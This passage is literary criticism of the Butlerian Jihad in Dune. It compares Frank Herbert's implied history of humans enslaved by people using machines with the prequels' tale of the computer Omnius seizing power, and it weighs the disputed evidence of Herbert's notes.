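He and Barnard warned instead that "you are already being taken advantage of by people with computers." Businesses and governments were trading in private information. Billing departments timed their bills to miss a customer's last payment, overcharging millions of people by a little. Employees blamed their own mistakes on "computer error", which the book calls a lie that leads to "a destructive dependency". This is close to what Mohiam tells Paul, although she is talking about slavery rather than overcharging.

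Later in the book they say that "it is not our tools that are at fault", and blame how people use those tools and the beliefs people invest in them. They also question the power structures that have grown up around these systems.

Their remedy is the opposite of the Butlerian Jihad. They thought that banning computers would only drive them underground, and that ordinary people should get their own and learn to use them. They were happy to hand over dull routines such as household accounts to computers, but wanted people to keep judgment and creative work. They stood to gain from this advice, since they were also promoting their own programming system and had a patent application pending. Even so, Frank Herbert would not have written this book if he had wanted real people to follow the Butlerians.

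Frank Herbert himself dismissed the fear of a computer takeover in 1980, which also makes one of Anderson's remarks look odd. Anderson told White that this fear belonged to the sixties and added, of Frank Herbert, "that's how he set up this whole future", without realizing how close his own view was to Frank Herbert's.

### The case against the prequels

Gwern argues that Brian Herbert and Anderson turned the war into an uprising of robots bent on exterminating humanity, which it was not in Frank Herbert's original. Gwern's evidence includes a sermon that Leto II experiences through an ancestor's memory, in which the preacher says that humans must "set their own guidelines" and get rid of "the things which destroy us as humans". Gwern finds this a strange way to rally people whom machines are trying to kill.

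Elsewhere Frank Herbert writes that an artificial intelligence once "guided" people, which would be a very mild word for a thousand years of slavery.

Gwern also bases an argument on Paul's sister Alia. She too has ancestral memories, so she should know what happened in the war. Yet she longs for a "compliant machine" to replace Duncan Idaho, her human adviser, and thinks, "You could never distrust a machine." Gwern reasons that Alia could not think this if she remembered a machine enslaving humanity and nearly wiping it out, so Frank Herbert can't have had anything like Omnius in mind.

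This is good evidence but not quite proof. Alia might wish for a compliant machine because she remembers one that wasn't. Her remark about distrust is harder to explain away, although she is a poor judge of many things by then.

A weaker argument comes from a passage in which Odrade, a Bene Gesserit leader, senses that "mob motivation" powered the war. Gwern argues that people fighting for survival don't need a mob to motivate them. But people in danger form mobs too, and the slaves in the prequels form something like one.

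Some of Frank Herbert's writing supports the opposite view. The glossary of *Dune* defines the Jihad as a crusade against "computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots", so the people of the time had robots that were more than tools. In *God Emperor of Dune*, a young woman named Siona has a vision of seeking machines closing in on the last humans as they cower in burrows. Gwern includes this passage too, and takes it to mean that self-guided weapons would eventually have hunted down the whole species.

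Frank Herbert did imagine machines killing everyone, but in a possible future that Leto is trying to prevent rather than in the history of the Jihad. Brian Herbert could fairly cite Siona's vision of that future in support of "beware of thinking machines", though it doesn't support his and Anderson's account of the war.

The blogger Adam Whitehead makes a similar case in The Wertzone's *Winds of Dune* (2009). He thinks the original novels imply a first strike by a religious cult against machines and their human allies. He adds that Omnius should have won easily in the prequels, given how superior its resources were. He may be right about the cult, but the passages Gwern collects don't describe how the fighting began or which side was stronger. The critics are also filling gaps, though less freely than the novelists did. Popular Science, for example, writes of a ruling class of technocrats,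 but Mohiam mentions only "other men with machines".

### What the notes could settle

Brian Herbert and Anderson reply that they had more to work from than their readers do. Brian Herbert told the Science Fiction Book Club that they had found more than a thousand pages of his father's notes. He said everything they wrote in the series was based on those notes, his father's published work and "the inspiration he passed on to us". Other people could in principle check the notes, but not the inspiration.

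White asked Anderson how much of the background, such as the war to free humanity, Frank Herbert had already planned. Anderson answered that Frank Herbert "did seem to have it all mapped out". He went straight on to admire how few mistakes the six original novels contain, so he may have meant the whole series rather than the war.

His other statements are more modest, and several appear in Pope's collection, *The Alleged "Dune 7 Notes"*. In July 1999, Anderson said the papers included "some back-history on the Butlerian Jihad". In June 2002, just before the first war novel came out, he said the notes gave them a broad outline of the great events behind *Dune* but "none of the details". If so, he and Brian Herbert supplied the details, and the machines' rule over humanity could have been part of the outline or one of those details. According to Whitehead, the two men have said in interviews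 that they invented Omnius and Erasmus.

Byron Merritt, Frank Herbert's grandson, gave the most direct testimony in their favor. He told a Russian fan site in December 2004 that he had seen the papers and that the basic history in the prequels came straight from them. He didn't say which events he meant.

Pope and other hostile fans stress that the page counts keep changing. Brian Herbert spoke of 1,300 pages of notes in 1999, while Anderson usually says 3,000. In 2006 Brian Herbert said the outline for the unwritten seventh novel ran to two and a half or three pages, but by 2009 the figure was thirty. This is careless at best, but it doesn't show that the notes are fake. Frank Herbert told Turner that he collected material in labeled folders and had filled a drawer by the time he began writing *Dune*, so it would be surprising if he had left nothing behind. The total matters less than the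 number of pages about the war, which neither Brian Herbert nor Anderson seems to have given.

Outsiders can read very little of this material. Writers Write's *Big Advance for New Dune Novels* announced *The Road to Dune*, a companion volume with unpublished chapters from *Dune* and *Dune Messiah*, but mentioned no notes on the machine war. Anderson has posted a photograph of two floppy disks labeled as Frank Herbert's and says several editors have read the outline they contain, but that outline is for the seventh novel, which is set long after the war.

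In 2004 the two men said they wouldn't publish the notes and outline because people would then know the whole story before the novels told it. That was a reasonable answer until *Sandworms of Dune* finished the story in 2007. That same year a fan, SC, asked Anderson which ideas about the Jihad came from Brian Herbert's conversations with his father. SC's post, *Email Interview with Kevin J. Anderson*, includes no reply.

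At the end of Frank Herbert's last Dune novel, an old couple called Daniel and Marty talk about the Tleilaxu Masters, a caste of genetic engineers. Marty says the Masters gave them the power to absorb other people's memories, and the conversation implies that the couple are Face Dancers, the shape-shifters whom the Masters created. In Brian Herbert and Anderson's sequels, they turn out to be Omnius and Erasmus, two ancient computers. According to SC, Brian Herbert and Anderson said the notes traced the couple's origins to the Butlerian Jihad. The notes may do so, but the published scene is very hard to reconcile with the sequels. This is a good reason not to assume that a few old hints about the war would have constrained the co-authors.

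Gwern quotes Willis McNelly, a friend of Frank Herbert's, as saying that he and Herbert meant to write a novel about the war together, and that Herbert had approved his general plot and first chapter. Anderson says Frank Herbert wanted to write the story with Brian. Both could be true, but McNelly had nothing in writing from Frank Herbert about the plan, so his account is no easier to check than Anderson's.

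### Where the two versions part

The critics tend to overlook how well the prequels begin. *The Legends Of Dune*, axis-techno-geek's Slashdot review of *The Butlerian Jihad*, describes a humanity that has lost its drive and left its everyday tasks to intelligent machines, which the Titans then use to seize power. This closely follows Mohiam's history, in which people hand things over to machines and other people with machines enslave them. Much of Gwern's complaint is about what happens in the novels after the Titans' first century.

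The two versions diverge when the Titan Xerxes gives his network too much access. It becomes Omnius, and the humans who once owned it become its servants. Frank Herbert's characters never describe this takeover. A thousand years of rule by a computer would be an odd omission, even if Mohiam is compressing a long history into two sentences.

The two dangers call for different precautions. A machine that reliably does what its owner wants would solve the problem of Omnius. It would not reduce the danger Mohiam describes, and might increase it, since a tyrant would also prefer an obedient machine.

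It also changes the meaning of the ban. In the prequels, people have good reason to destroy Omnius, and the trouble starts when zealots go on to smash harmless devices. For Mohiam, even a docile computer can do harm by becoming a crutch. That gives the sweeping ban a purpose beyond fanaticism, though Frank Herbert didn't make the people who imposed it especially wise. He called the war "two generations of chaos", and he wrote Odrade's remark about the mob. He agrees with Brian Herbert and Anderson more about the mob than about the machines.
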